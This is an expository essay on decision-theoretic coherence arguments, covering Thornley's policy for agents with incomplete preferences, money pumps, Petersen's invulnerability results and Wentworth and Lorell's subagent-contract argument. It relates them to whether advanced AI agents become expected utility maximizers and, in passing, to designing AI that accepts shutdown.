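Thornley replied that a rock is the wrong limiting case because we can represent it as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. Another commenter called the rock "a fancy Rorschach test" and thought it fits either description, since it never acts.

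They were right about the rock, but the comparison exposes a weakness in using dominance as a test of competence. Whether a strategy is dominated depends on the agent's own preferences. The more pairs of options an agent leaves unranked, the fewer ways it can do worse by its own standards, and an agent that ranked nothing could never do worse. So avoiding dominated strategies does not by itself show that an agent is competent. Yudkowsky reasonably asked for an agent that has enough preferences to steer the future.

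Thornley offered the example of an agent with a preferential gap between the egg and the album, and told Yudkowsky to imagine it as powerful and future-steering as he liked. Yudkowsky asked what this agent does, "under a couple of different sense inputs", that is incoherent but not dominated. The next reply asked him to define "incoherent", since the discussion would be circular if the word only meant failing to maximize expected utility. Yudkowsky returned to the rock example and asked whether Thornley could point to anything besides rocks and "various things that are intermediate between agents and rocks".

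A simple case shows why the behaviour he asked for is hard to produce. An agent sees a coin land, then chooses between the egg and the album on heads, or between the egg minus a dollar and the album on tails. It has no preference between the album and either version of the egg, so it might take the album on heads and the egg minus a dollar on tails. No utility function allows this as a fixed rule, because the album would have to be worth at least as much as the egg, and the egg minus a dollar at least as much as the album. The egg minus a dollar would then be worth at least as much as the egg, but the agent prefers the egg.

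But the rule is also a bad one. It gives the agent the album half the time and the egg minus a dollar the other half. If the agent instead took the egg on heads and the album on tails, it would get each prize just as often without losing the dollar. That is better as long as the agent doesn't care which side of the coin brings which prize. The other three rules each fit some utility function, so the only incoherent rule here is dominated, as Yudkowsky would expect.

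Thornley's policy as he worded it doesn't prevent this mistake, because if the coin lands tails, the agent has never turned down the egg. To avoid it, the agent has to compare whole plans before the toss and then stick to a good one. Anyone who watches only this game could then take the agent for an expected utility maximizer. The gaps in its preferences could show only in what it does, or would have done, in other games.

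### Forgone money and the unanswered question

Yudkowsky then added that agents are dominated when they "forego free money", not just when someone pumps money out of them. This is true on Thornley's own definition. For example, an agent that follows Wentworth's rule of trading only for something better can miss out on a free dollar even if no one takes money from it. The extended version of Thornley's policy avoids this loss if the agent knows what offers are coming.

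One commenter guessed that Yudkowsky was making a broader claim, that agents with gaps in their preferences would turn down obviously good deals. The commenter replied that someone with no preference between an apple and a banana could still accept a banana plus $10,000 for their apple. A gap can be narrow enough that adding a large sum to one option makes the agent prefer it.

If the agent refused $9,999 but accepted $10,000, the commenter thought this would be more like a dealer's spread between buying and selling prices than a secret exchange rate. Expected utility maximizers can also have such a spread when they are uncertain. Thornley said elsewhere in the thread that a preferential gap needn't close at any price, though in humans it often will. An agent whose gap never closes could refuse the banana plus any sum of money, even though this looks like waste to an observer, because it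 would have to give up the apple and never preferred the banana and the money to it.

Someone asked Yudkowsky how the agent in the essay is dominated, and a later comment repeated the question because it seemed important. He didn't answer in the thread. A general remark about free money isn't an answer, because it doesn't identify an available option that the agent strictly prefers to what it got.

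A related question about competition also went unanswered. One commenter imagined two agents that collect apples and bananas. The first maximizes the number of whichever fruit it has fewer of. The second follows Thornley's policy and prefers one bundle to another only if it contains more of one fruit and no fewer of the other. With three apples and one banana, the first agent would want to swap an apple for a banana, while the second would have no preference between swapping and not swapping. The commenter asked how the first agent would defeat the second if both were put in a simulated world and made much more intelligent.

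Another participant accepted that agents of both kinds are possible, but argued that the theorems and money pumps "strongly hint" that the interesting ones are expected utility maximizers. He or she said an agent can avoid dominated strategies either by meeting all the usual conditions on its preferences, or by dropping one and relying on knowing its trades, reasoning backwards and sticking to a particular policy. Thornley agreed with that description, and also that an agent with a single gap differs only very slightly from a maximizer. But he pointed out that an agent can have any number of gaps without following dominated strategies, and may then behave quite differently.

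He even thought it could well be right that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding precisely how it works, will get something very close to an expected utility maximizer. He mainly wanted to deny that if people manage to build a powerful agent of some other kind, the theorems and money pumps make it likely to become a maximizer later.

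## Whether an agent that follows the policy has complete preferences after all

Thornley's policy protects an agent with preferential gaps by having it remember what it has turned down. Charlie Steiner and Lucius Bushnaq, who both work on alignment, objected in the comments on his essay that this memory makes the agent's preferences effectively complete. They argued that decision theory describes how an agent behaves, whatever goes on inside it, so if an agent that remembers its refusals behaves as though its preferences were complete, it has complete preferences in the theory's sense.

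When the agent swaps its Fabergé egg for the wedding album and then refuses to pay a dollar to swap back, an observer can account for both choices by giving the egg and the album a utility of 5 each, and the egg less a dollar a utility of 4. The observer can do the same for any finite series of trades that the agent knew about in advance, as long as chance plays no part and the agent's strict preferences are transitive. Under the extended version of the policy, the agent strictly prefers no alternative to the outcome it ends up with, so the observer can put that outcome at the top of a complete ranking without contradicting any of the agent's strict preferences.

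Anyone who accepts the usual meaning of "representable" should take this seriously. Robert, the hospital administrator, never thinks about a price per life, but he counts as a maximizer because he spends as if he had set one. If matching behavior is enough in his case, it's not obvious why it shouldn't be enough for the album's owner.

### What the preferences are about

Thornley replied that coherence arguments can't be used to predict anything about an agent until someone specifies what the agent is ranking. His example was an agent that trades ice-cream flavours in a circle. Suppose it pays to swap vanilla for chocolate, chocolate for strawberry, and strawberry for vanilla. If the agent is ranking flavours, its preferences are circular and it has wasted its money. But perhaps it is ranking whole histories, and prefers a history with three swaps to one with none. In that case it hasn't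 wasted its money, and its preferences can be complete and transitive.

Any behaviour fits some utility function over histories, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. If the coherence argument allows functions like that, its conclusion is true of advanced AI, but it is equally true of the pizza customer, so we can't infer from it that a machine will seek power. To make a prediction, a defender has to assume something more specific, for example that the agent ranks eggs and albums without regard to how it got them.

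If a preference has to hold regardless of what the agent turned down earlier, the agent's preferences are still incomplete. After turning down the egg, it always chooses the album over the egg minus a dollar. But if someone offers it only those two things, and it never had a chance at the egg, it might take either. Someone who thinks its preferences are complete could include the history in the outcomes, so that "the album after refusing the egg" is a different outcome from "the album", but the same move would make the ice-cream buyer's choices count as coherent too.

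Thornley, posting as EJT, later made a similar point about circular preferences. An agent with such preferences can also avoid a money pump by making a plan and sticking to it. At the last step, it will then reliably choose some option B over A−, although it would reliably choose A− over B if those were the only options it had ever been offered. To represent both choices, B would need both a higher and a lower utility than A−, so avoiding the pump doesn't make the agent an expected utility maximizer.

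### One run or many

In that later discussion, someone told Thornley that his policy makes an agent "behaviorally indistinguishable" from one with complete preferences. Thornley replied that his policy allows an agent to trade A for B, trade B back for A, and then decline to trade A for B+, an improved version of B. If the first two trades showed that the agent was indifferent between A and B, it should have accepted B+.

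The critic replied that he had meant a single sequence of actions. He was asking whether, given what the agent did on one occasion and what it believed about the world, we could construct a utility function over outcomes that would have produced those actions. In this case we could. An agent that likes A best might go from A to B and back again before stopping, since a maximizer need not take the shortest route.

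He was right about single sequences, but a function that fits one run may predict the next one badly. A function that ranks A above B implies that the agent will choose A over B again tomorrow, while an agent with a gap between A and B might choose B. Suppose we start the same agent many times, give it one choice each time, and find that it always takes A+ over A, sometimes takes A over B, and sometimes takes B over A+. No utility function fits all these choices, so we can find the gap from behaviour alone, provided that "behaviour" includes what the agent does in other situations.

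A machine's preferences are harder to infer if it settles gaps in them by a fixed habit. If it always takes the album over both the egg and the egg with a dollar, those choices also fit a utility function that ranks the album highest. We need other evidence to tell whether the machine prefers the album or merely has a rule for picking it.

### Changing a policy and changing a preference

In 2024 a commenter called Dweomite said they couldn't see the conceptual difference between an agent changing its policy and changing its preferences. The agent could change its policy so that from now on it always chooses the album over the egg minus a dollar. Or it could change its preferences so that it strictly prefers the album, which would remove the gap.

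Thornley wrote in the essay that his policy never requires an agent to change or act against its preferences. He later told Dweomite that he should have written "strict preferences". This is a real concession, because the policy can give the agent a disposition that looks just like a new strict preference, even though it never overturns an existing one.

He said that whether it is a new preference depends on what we mean by "preference", and he offered two definitions. On the first, an agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X over Y. Adopting the policy then amounts to forming a preference, and Dweomite is right. The second also requires the agent to take opportunities to shift probability from Y to X. Suppose the agent holds a ticket that will yield either the album or the egg less a dollar, with equal chances, and it can pull a lever to raise the album's chance to 60 per cent. An agent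 that prefers the album in the second sense will pull the lever, but an agent that only has a rule about which of the two to pick may not.

The fuller definition is more useful for predicting what an AI will do, since a machine acting in the world is nearly always choosing between gambles. It also helps with the machine that always picks the album. As EJT, Thornley pointed out that an agent following his policy can refuse to pay anything to shift probability between A and B, and also refuse to pay anything to shift it between A and B+. An agent with complete preferences can't do both. If it is indifferent between A and B, then it prefers B+ to A, and a small enough price for a better chance of B+ is worth paying. (Thornley's design for AI that accepts shutdown relies on this pattern.)

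Anthony DiGiovanni approached Dweomite's question by arguing that what an observer can infer from a choice depends on the decision tree in which the agent makes it. An observer who sees only the final step, where the agent keeps the album and refuses the egg minus a dollar, may conclude that it prefers the album. But the agent could have kept the egg earlier without paying anything. An observer who knows this can explain the refusal without supposing any preference between the two options at the final step.

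### Which gaps close

Lauro Langosco asked whether a long-lived agent's preferences would in effect become complete as it refused more and more options. Thornley conceded that after a sufficiently varied set of choices, the agent would have to act as if its preferences were complete.

For example, suppose the agent has no preference between the album and the egg, and that adding or removing a couple of dollars doesn't change this. Offers arrive one at a time without warning, and the agent can always keep what it has. The table shows what the agent would do at each stage if it had to choose between the album and another option.

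| What the agent has done so far | Egg less $1 | Egg | Egg plus $1 | Egg plus $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused nothing | Either | Either | Either | Either |
| Taken the album over the egg | Album | Either | Either | Either |
| Kept the album when offered the egg plus $1 | Album | Album | Either | Either |

Each time the agent refuses an option, it rules out everything worse than that option, so the gaps in its preferences close, starting with the worst options. Which option it then seems to prefer depends on what it happened to pick. If it had taken the egg at the beginning and kept it when offered the album plus a dollar, it would now seem to prefer the egg.

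Suppose someone offers the egg plus $1 again, and this time the agent accepts. It has given up the album, so it will no longer take the album less $1. It may go back and forth between the album and the egg plus $1, but it won't accept a dollar less with either. An agent that was indifferent between the two would behave the same way. Offering the egg plus $2 could reveal the difference, because an indifferent agent would always take it over the album, and this agent might not.

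If offers can keep improving, the agent will always have gaps in its preferences among options better than those it has refused. But suppose nobody can add more than $2 to the egg or the album. An agent that has refused the best deal of each kind, and holds one of them, will accept only the other. It has no preference between them, but nobody can make a better offer to test whether this is a gap or indifference. A utility function that gives both deals the top score will fit everything the agent does as long as it can keep one of them, so Thornley's concession is correct for this agent.

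This assumes that refusals count forever. If they lapse whenever some uncertainty resolves, as they do under Thornley's corrected policy, the gaps in the agent's preferences return, but so does the risk of paying to get the old egg back. To be safe from the pump over some period, the agent has to let its refusals during that period restrict its choices.

### Petersen's rule

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen tried to determine formally whether an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid every sure loss, and whether doing so gradually completes its preferences.

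He starts from Suzumura consistency, a condition weaker than transitivity and named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. Preferences meet it if they contain no cycle in which the agent likes each option at least as much as the next and likes at least one of them strictly more. The machine that compares only nearby flats meets this condition, although its preferences aren't transitive. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C doesn't. Preferences can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking exactly when they are Suzumura consistent.

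For a single choice, Petersen borrows a rule called Strong Maximality from the philosopher Richard Bradley. The agent first strikes out every option if it strictly prefers another. It then strikes out any remaining option if it is indifferent between that option and one already struck out. For example, suppose an agent prefers a perfect egg to a chipped one, is indifferent between the chipped egg and a vase, and cannot compare the vase with the perfect egg. It strikes out the chipped egg and then the vase. An agent with transitive preferences never needs the second step, since it would already prefer the perfect egg to the vase.

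Petersen then adapts the rule to a series of choices and calls the result Dynamic Strong Maximality. It applies to plans, and a plan specifies what to do in every situation that might arise. At each choice, the agent does the following:

1. It lists the plans still open to it.
2. It applies Strong Maximality and keeps the plans that are acceptable now.
3. If several are left, it drops any that was strictly worse than another plan at an earlier point, and picks freely from the rest.

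In the two-trade pump, the agent can keep the egg, swap it and keep the album, or swap it and then pay a dollar to swap back. The last plan is strictly worse than keeping the egg, so the agent rules it out at the start. If the agent swaps, its current preferences at the second choice allow it either to keep the album or to pay to swap back. But it has already ruled out paying to swap back, so it keeps the album. Petersen stresses that the rule never requires an agent to choose against its preferences. The agent applies its current preferences first and uses its earlier comparison of plans only to break ties. One commenter proposed repairing Thornley's policy in the same way after the case of the losing ticket.

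### What the rule guarantees

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences can never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it to. An agent is invulnerable if it is both unexploitable and opportunistic.

The first property, unexploitability, is easy to secure. A forcing money pump needs a cycle with at least one strict preference, and Suzumura consistency rules out such cycles. As long as chance plays no part, an agent that follows Strong Maximality is therefore unexploitable even if it never looks ahead. Opportunism is harder to secure because the two-trade pump is non-forcing, and an agent that doesn't plan can still make both trades.

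Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should treat its own future choices, so Petersen gives a separate result for each of the standard views. A "naive" agent chooses a plan and reconsiders it at every step of carrying it out. If it follows Dynamic Strong Maximality and there are no chance events, it can end up only with outcomes that were acceptable at the start. Petersen extends this result to uncertain cases in which the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

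A "sophisticated" agent works backwards from its predictions of what it will do later. If its preferences have gaps, it often can't predict this, so it divides the problem into separate versions, one for each choice it might make, solves them all and picks its favourite solution. Petersen shows that the dynamic rule is enough to protect this agent, while Strong Maximality is not. For this agent he can also drop the restriction on probabilities, so the result covers games in which a predictor arranges the prizes according to what it expects the agent to do.

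The remaining kind of agent is "resolute," meaning that it carries out its original plan even if it would later prefer not to. Petersen omits the formal proof for this case because, by construction, such an agent never follows a plan that was worse than another from the start.

These results go well beyond the short proof in Thornley's essay, which assumed transitive strict preferences and left out chance. They still assume that the decision tree is finite, that the agent's preferences stay the same as it moves through the tree, and that its beliefs are precise probabilities. To compare gambles, Petersen uses a theorem of Bradley's that represents the agent by a set of utility-like functions, each of which fills the gaps in the agent's preferences differently. The agent prefers one plan to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher.

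This settles the coin-toss case that Thornley's wording didn't cover. The bad plan there is to take the album on heads and the egg less a dollar on tails. Every function gives it a lower score than taking the egg on heads and the album on tails, so the agent rejects it before the toss. But the agent must then carry out the plan it chose instead. One acceptable plan is to take the album either way, and another is to take the egg on heads and the egg less a dollar on tails. If the agent chose afresh after the toss, it could follow the first plan on heads and the second on tails, which would amount to following the bad plan.

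### Whether past choices restrict later ones

Petersen calls the gradual closing of gaps "trammelling", and he treats it differently depending on what the agent knows about its future.

Petersen argues that no trammelling occurs if the agent knows the decision tree, or at least has a probability for every form the tree might take. He wrote this part with Eric Chen, and it is a conceptual argument rather than a proof. Petersen and Chen distinguish between what an agent's preferences permit, what those preferences require, and what the agent actually does. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will reach the hay, but it chose that direction arbitrarily, and its preferences equally permitted the other. Similarly, if an agent has already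 planned for every contingency, its later choices only carry out the plan and don't take away any freedom it had when it chose the plan.

That argument can't be used when the agent fails to foresee some of its choices, as in the table of eggs and albums. The agent takes the album, expecting no more offers, and then gets more. Petersen proves several results for this case, leaving chance events aside.

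If the later offers include only options available from the start, no gaps close. In the table, the agent that has taken the album over the egg can still choose either one. The gap that closed was between the album and the egg less a dollar, and the egg less a dollar was not an original option.

New options can close gaps in the agent's preferences. To stay opportunistic, the agent now needs a stronger rule, in Petersen's words "to never pick something if you knew that you could've had something better before". Petersen also has to assume that the agent's preferences are transitive. Otherwise, it can end up like the machine that gave up flat A for flat C and then learned about flat B. Given transitivity, he proves that the agent can still choose either of two options if it can't compare them and has encountered nothing strictly better than either. Every "Either" in the table meets that condition.

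He then puts a limit on how many gaps can close. Suppose the agent's options fall into classes, and it can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. Deals that include the egg might form one class and deals that include the album another. However many surprises the agent meets, it can still choose freely among the best options from the different classes, so the number of options it can choose freely between never falls below the number of classes.

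I think Petersen's conclusion that full completion won't occur is compatible with what Thornley had conceded to Langosco, though the two seem to conflict. Thornley was talking about how the agent acts, and Petersen's theorem guarantees only that some choices stay arbitrary, as they also would for an indifferent agent. In the example where nobody can add more than $2, the two best deals survive, as the theorem requires, but from then on the agent behaves as though they were tied.

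The division into classes also requires that an agent able to compare A with B and B with C can compare A with C. Suppose the agent has no preference between the egg and the album but prefers the egg plus $10,000 to the album. It can compare the album with the egg plus $10,000, and the egg plus $10,000 with the egg, but it can't compare the album with the egg. Its options therefore don't fall into classes, and Petersen's limit doesn't apply to it. The limit covers agents whose preference gaps remain no matter how much money is added to either option, and designers might build such an agent deliberately.

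### Wentworth's reply to Petersen

A couple of months later, John Wentworth commented on the post, arguing that *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* defines trammelling wrongly. As he understood the rule, the agent somehow picks one of several permissible plans when it is switched on, and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He thought it was wrong to call this "no trammelling" because nobody knew in advance which plan the agent would pick. In his view, the proposal only "frontloads" all the trammelling into the first moment. For practical purposes, such as getting an AI to accept shutdown, he cared much more about what the agent would go on to do than about what its preferences had once permitted.

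Petersen answered with an example of a single choice. Suppose an agent can have A, A+ or B, prefers A+ to A, and can't compare B with either. If it picks B, we can't infer that it strictly prefers B to A+, because it might pick A+ if we offered the same three options again. Petersen argued that the same is true of choosing a plan, so the agent doesn't have complete preferences even at the moment it chooses.

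Wentworth then restated the problem as whether the agent's revealed preferences, those an observer could infer from its behaviour, would become complete. Petersen replied that limited behaviour reveals very little. A choice under uncertainty depends on the agent's beliefs as well as its preferences, so an observer can't determine the preferences from the choice alone. The purpose of inferring an agent's preferences is to predict its future choices, and a wrongly inferred preference for B would predict them badly.

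This answer is good if we can present the agent with the same choice again, but weaker for a machine that runs once. Suppose an AI chooses a plan for its whole working life on its first day and never revises it. The gaps in its preferences would make that choice hard to predict, but afterward a utility function would describe the AI quite well. Petersen agreed with Wentworth that having several permissible plans is not enough to make an AI accept shutdown, and said that Thornley's proposal adds further requirements for that purpose.

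### Gaps between gambles

Later work has examined how far gaps between prizes carry over to gambles on those prizes. Suppose a coin toss decided which of two closed boxes contains the egg and which the album. Someone then adds a dollar to the left box. Must an agent that can't compare the egg with the album prefer the left box?

In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025), Francis and Gustafsson describe a conflict between two principles in cases like this one. Under Stochastic Dominance, you must prefer a gamble that gives you the same chances of outcomes you like better. The left-hand box offers an even chance of the egg plus a dollar or the album plus a dollar, which is better than the right-hand box's even chance of the egg or the album, so you must prefer it. Under Statewise Maximality, you need not disprefer a gamble that is guaranteed not to give you an outcome you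 disprefer. Whichever way the coin fell, one box holds the egg and the other the album, and the extra dollar doesn't settle the choice between them, so under this principle you need not prefer the left-hand box.

Francis and Gustafsson argue for Stochastic Dominance. Petersen's agent also takes the left-hand box, because every function in its set scores that box higher. The difference is half the value of adding a dollar to the egg plus half the value of adding a dollar to the album. An agent can therefore have a preferential gap between two prizes and still choose between gambles on them exactly as a maximizer would. If an AI faces many choices like the one between the boxes, an observer may see few signs of its gaps, even though it still has them all.

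### The price of remembering

JenniferRM objected to the policy because memory uses resources. An agent that follows Thornley's policy has to store its refusals and consult them before each new choice, while an expected utility maximizer needs only the scores of the two options it is choosing between and can forget what it has refused.

The agent doesn't need to store every option it has turned down. Once it has refused the egg plus a dollar, it can delete its earlier refusal of the plain egg, which adds nothing. If its options fall into classes like Petersen's, one entry for each class is enough. But someone who has turned down a hundred jobs, each better than the others in some way he can't weigh against the rest, would need to remember all hundred. A computer can easily store that many, and using scores takes work too, since an agent has to calculate them and keep them consistent. The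 objection is stronger when choices are frequent and the options differ in many ways, because the list grows and the agent has to search it every time it chooses.

Another critic made a similar complaint about Petersen's rule. He argued that anyone who could build an agent with gaps that follows the rule could build one with complete preferences at least as easily, and that agent wouldn't need the rule. The agent with gaps could also make the change itself. After refusing the egg plus a dollar in favour of the album, it could rank the album higher from then on and delete the record of the refusal. It would keep all its existing strict preferences and have one less thing to remember.

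## Whether an agent with incomplete preferences would bargain its way to one utility function

Some of Thornley's critics thought an agent with preferential gaps would choose to close them. The most developed version of this argument treats the agent as a committee whose members each have an ordinary utility function. The agent has a gap wherever its members disagree. Members who keep blocking each other's favourite trades can all do better by making a deal, after which the committee may act as if it had one utility function.

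### Several utility functions instead of one

Economists modeled the committee mathematically long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Hill (2016) describes the usual approach, which is to drop Completeness, keep the other standard axioms, and replace the single utility function or probability measure with a set of them. The agent likes X at least as much as Y only when X scores at least as high as Y on every function in the set.

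Suppose the agent with the Fabergé egg has two utility functions. Both score the wedding album 5 and add 1 for an extra dollar, but the first scores the egg 8 and the second scores it 2. Both rank the egg with a dollar above the egg alone. The first ranks the egg above the album and the second ranks it below, and adding a dollar to the egg changes neither ranking, since the scores become 9 against 5 and 3 against 5. Together the two functions reproduce a gap in the agent's preferences that no single function could.

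In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann showed that an agent without complete preferences can still have a utility function that gives a higher score to whatever it strictly prefers, although a higher score doesn't imply a preference. In the 1980s the economist Truman Bewley studied agents that are unsure of the odds. His agent has one utility function but a set of probability distributions, and it prefers one option to another only if that option has higher expected utility under all of them. Bewley also assumed inertia, meaning that the agent keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative.

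Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the full result for known probabilities in 2004. Technical conditions aside, preferences over lotteries satisfy transitivity, Independence and a form of Continuity exactly when some set of utility functions represents them by this unanimity rule. Proofs in this area often use Wald's tool, the separating hyperplane. According to *Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, an article in the *Annals of Statistics*, such a hyperplane yields the representation because the set of probability distributions is typically convex.

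Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, introduced measures of how incomplete an agent's preferences are, with separate measures for its beliefs and its tastes. The distinction matters here because better information might resolve incompleteness that comes from not knowing the odds, but not incompleteness about how to weigh an egg against an album. Both kinds are common. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, observed that people have incomplete preferences all the time, although this makes them irrational under orthodox theory, which includes no advice for them.

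### Drawing one function at random

In the comments on Thornley's essay, DaemonicSigil conjectured that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences behaves as if it drew a utility function at random before each game and then maximized it. Thornley offered a multi-utility theorem in support.

The agent has to keep the function it draws until the game ends. If it drew again at every choice, it might swap the egg for the album while using the second function above, then pay a dollar to swap back while using the first, which is the loss Thornley's policy prevents.

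The theorem doesn't quite prove the conjecture. The street trader's choice between umbrellas, sunglasses and newspapers shows why, if two utility functions replace the two kinds of weather. An agent that can't toss a coin may choose newspapers without passing up anything it strictly prefers, but a random draw would never lead it to newspapers, because they aren't best under any weighting of the functions. If the agent can toss a coin, the problem disappears, because the toss beats newspapers on both functions. When such mixtures are available and the set of functions is finite, Wald's geometric argument shows that every undominated option is best for some weighted average of the functions.

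How often the agent picks each option is a further problem for the conjecture. Suppose it picks the album over the plain egg 30 per cent of the time, but over the egg with a dollar 60 per cent of the time. Neither choice goes against a strict preference. But if the agent drew a utility function from its set with fixed odds, it could not pick the album more often against the egg with a dollar, because every function in the set ranks that option above the plain egg. The conjecture therefore holds only if the odds of drawing each function can change from game to game, or if something other than the agent's preferences keeps them fixed.

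Those repairs yield a weaker coherence theorem. If an agent satisfies the other axioms and can randomize, it avoids dominated plans only by choosing, in each game, a plan that is best for some utility function compatible with its preferences. Unlike the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, this one identifies a penalty for choosing otherwise, and it doesn't assume Completeness. But premise 1 of the coherence argument requires the same function in every game, and this agent's choices in one game reveal little about which function will fit its choices in the next.

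### Committees with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth argued that any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences can be viewed as a market or committee of subagents, each maximizing one of the utility functions in the set. A trade goes through only if no subagent vetoes it, which combines the unanimity rule with something like Bewley's inertia. His example was the world's financial markets. A market of utility-maximizing traders can be impossible to exploit, yet the trades it accepts depend on how it reached its present state, so no single utility function describes it.

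In June 2023, *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell 2023) quoted the opening of Wentworth's earlier post and declared it wrong. More than a year before, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had persuaded Wentworth that the post's model allowed traders to swap goods but not to sign contracts. If they can sign contracts, they will agree to stop vetoing some of each other's trades. The same reasoning applies to an agent with no separate parts, which can commit itself in advance or modify its own preferences. Neither man had developed the idea until Thornley entered a contest with a proposal that relied on preferential gaps. Wentworth then became "a lot more interested".

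### The pizza contract

The example in *Why Not Subagents?* has two subagents, John and David, who are choosing a pizza together.

| Utility to | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David get three chances to exchange their current pizza for a randomly chosen one, and either can veto an exchange. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John would veto a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a move from anchovy to pepperoni, so the pair has a gap between anchovy and each of the others. If they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, they keep the mushroom, even though taking the anchovy might have led to pepperoni if David had then agreed to the exchange.

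Under the contract, each of them gives up one veto. John will let anchovy replace mushroom, and David will let pepperoni replace anchovy. Each concession hurts the person who makes it. To keep the deal fair, they set the probability that each concession takes effect so that they get anchovy exactly as often as before. The only net change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

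Wentworth and Lorell don't calculate how often the pair ends up with each pizza. The table shows these percentages, assuming the pair starts with cheese and every offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings.

| Final pizza | No contract | Only John gives way | Both give way | John gives way, and David does with probability 7/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mushroom | 10.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
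| Pepperoni | 23.2 | 22.4 | 29.6 | 28.0 |
| Anchovy | 16.8 | 22.4 | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| Sausage | 48.8 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 48.8 |

In the last column, the only change is that 4.8 per cent of the outcomes have moved from mushroom to pepperoni. This raises the average utility for each of them from 3.02 to 3.07. They also have a joint utility function after the random draw, whatever the result. If David's concession takes effect, they rank sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. If it doesn't, they rank pepperoni and anchovy equal and won't trade one for the other.

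The general argument starts from what the post calls strong incompleteness. This means that the system prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. The egg, the egg with a dollar and the album fit this description. The argument then has three steps:

1. If preferences are strongly incomplete, some randomized contract keeps C as frequent as before and moves some probability from A to B.
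2. If they are not, the system's options fall into groups with no preferences inside a group, and it can rank the groups in a single order. Numbering the groups gives a utility function.
3. Strongly incomplete preferences are therefore unstable, since the system has a reason to replace them, and only utility maximizers are left.

Step 2 yields only a ranking of pizzas. An agent that follows this ranking could still violate Independence when it chooses between gambles, and so fail to maximize expected utility. When a commenter asked about that axiom, Wentworth said he hadn't dug into it much.

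The argument also doesn't select a particular contract. If both men always give way, David averages 3.06 and John 3.10, which is also better for both than having no contract. John would prefer this deal and David the randomized one. Wentworth and Lorell leave this choice as "a bargaining problem" and assume that the parties reach an agreement.

### One bargain or many

Suppose a coin toss decides which of two trades a pair of subagents is offered. On heads, the trade gives the first subagent 3 units of utility and takes 1 from the second, written (+3, −1). On tails, it is (−1, +3). If each vetoes the trade that would leave it worse off, they get (0, 0). If they agree beforehand to accept whichever trade comes, their expected gains are (1, 1), since each has an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 1. Someone who maximized the sum of their utilities would also accept both trades, because each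 adds 2 to the total.

But scales other than the sum also fit. If an observer gives the first subagent's utility a weight of w and the second's a weight of 1 − w, accepting both trades is the best plan whenever w is between a quarter and three-quarters. If w is higher, the best plan is to accept only the heads trade, which is worth (1.5, −0.5). That plan is also undominated. A second subagent with a real veto would block it, but an agent that merely has two utility functions could choose it.

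In another game, heads brings (+10, −1) and tails brings (−8, +2). Accepting both trades is worth (1, 0.5), so the pair would agree to that as well. Accepting both is best here only if w is between one-eleventh and one-fifth. An agent that accepts all four trades does better in each game, by both utility functions, than it would by refusing everything, but no single weighting makes accepting all four the best plan.

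The mismatch leads to a worse total if the agent plays several games. Suppose it knows it will play the first game twice and the second once. Accepting every trade is worth (3, 2.5) in total. If it instead refuses the heads trade in the first game both times and the tails trade in the second, the total is (4, 2.5), which is better for one subagent and no worse for the other. Once the agent can randomize, every undominated plan for the whole series uses one set of weights throughout.

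The pressure towards a single utility function applies only to situations that the agent plans for together, before any of them has come up. Subagents who sign a new contract for each game may be content with every contract and still end up with different weights each time. They would arrive at one function for an AI's whole working life only if a single contract covered everything the AI might face, with an agreed probability for each part.

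### Whether the agent needs a contract

Thornley replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the veto rule caused the problem. John and David judge each trade as though it were the last, so they can't accept anchovy as a step towards pepperoni. He proposed a different rule, Caprice, named after a similar rule by the philosopher Brian Weatherson. Under Caprice, the agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to something at least as good on all the agent's utility functions and better on at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences.

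An agent that follows the Caprice Rule, holds mushroom, and knows it will be offered anchovy and then pepperoni will reject the plan of keeping mushroom. It will make the first trade without needing a contract. In Thornley's words, "The Caprice Rule already does the shift." The rule also takes into account what the agent could still get, which the policy in EJT's original essay, as worded, did not.

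Thornley then argued that the agent has no reason to complete its preferences, whether or not it looks ahead. If it does, it can follow the Caprice Rule and has nothing to gain from completing them. Otherwise, it never finds out that it could have had pepperoni, so the loss gives it no reason to change. He accepted that a far-sighted designer or a training process might complete a short-sighted agent's preferences. He called this "a cool result in its own right" but thought it didn't vindicate the traditional coherence argument, in which the agent itself notices its losses and changes its preferences.

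One commenter doubted that the traditional argument depended on the agent noticing its losses. A short-sighted agent with circular preferences pays to go round the circle but gets what it prefers at every step, so it has no reason to object either. The commenter expected capable agents to lack circular preferences because something far-sighted had selected against the losses. If this reading of the coherence argument is right, Wentworth and Lorell have extended the argument to incomplete preferences, and the second horn of Thornley's dilemma does not rebut the extended argument.

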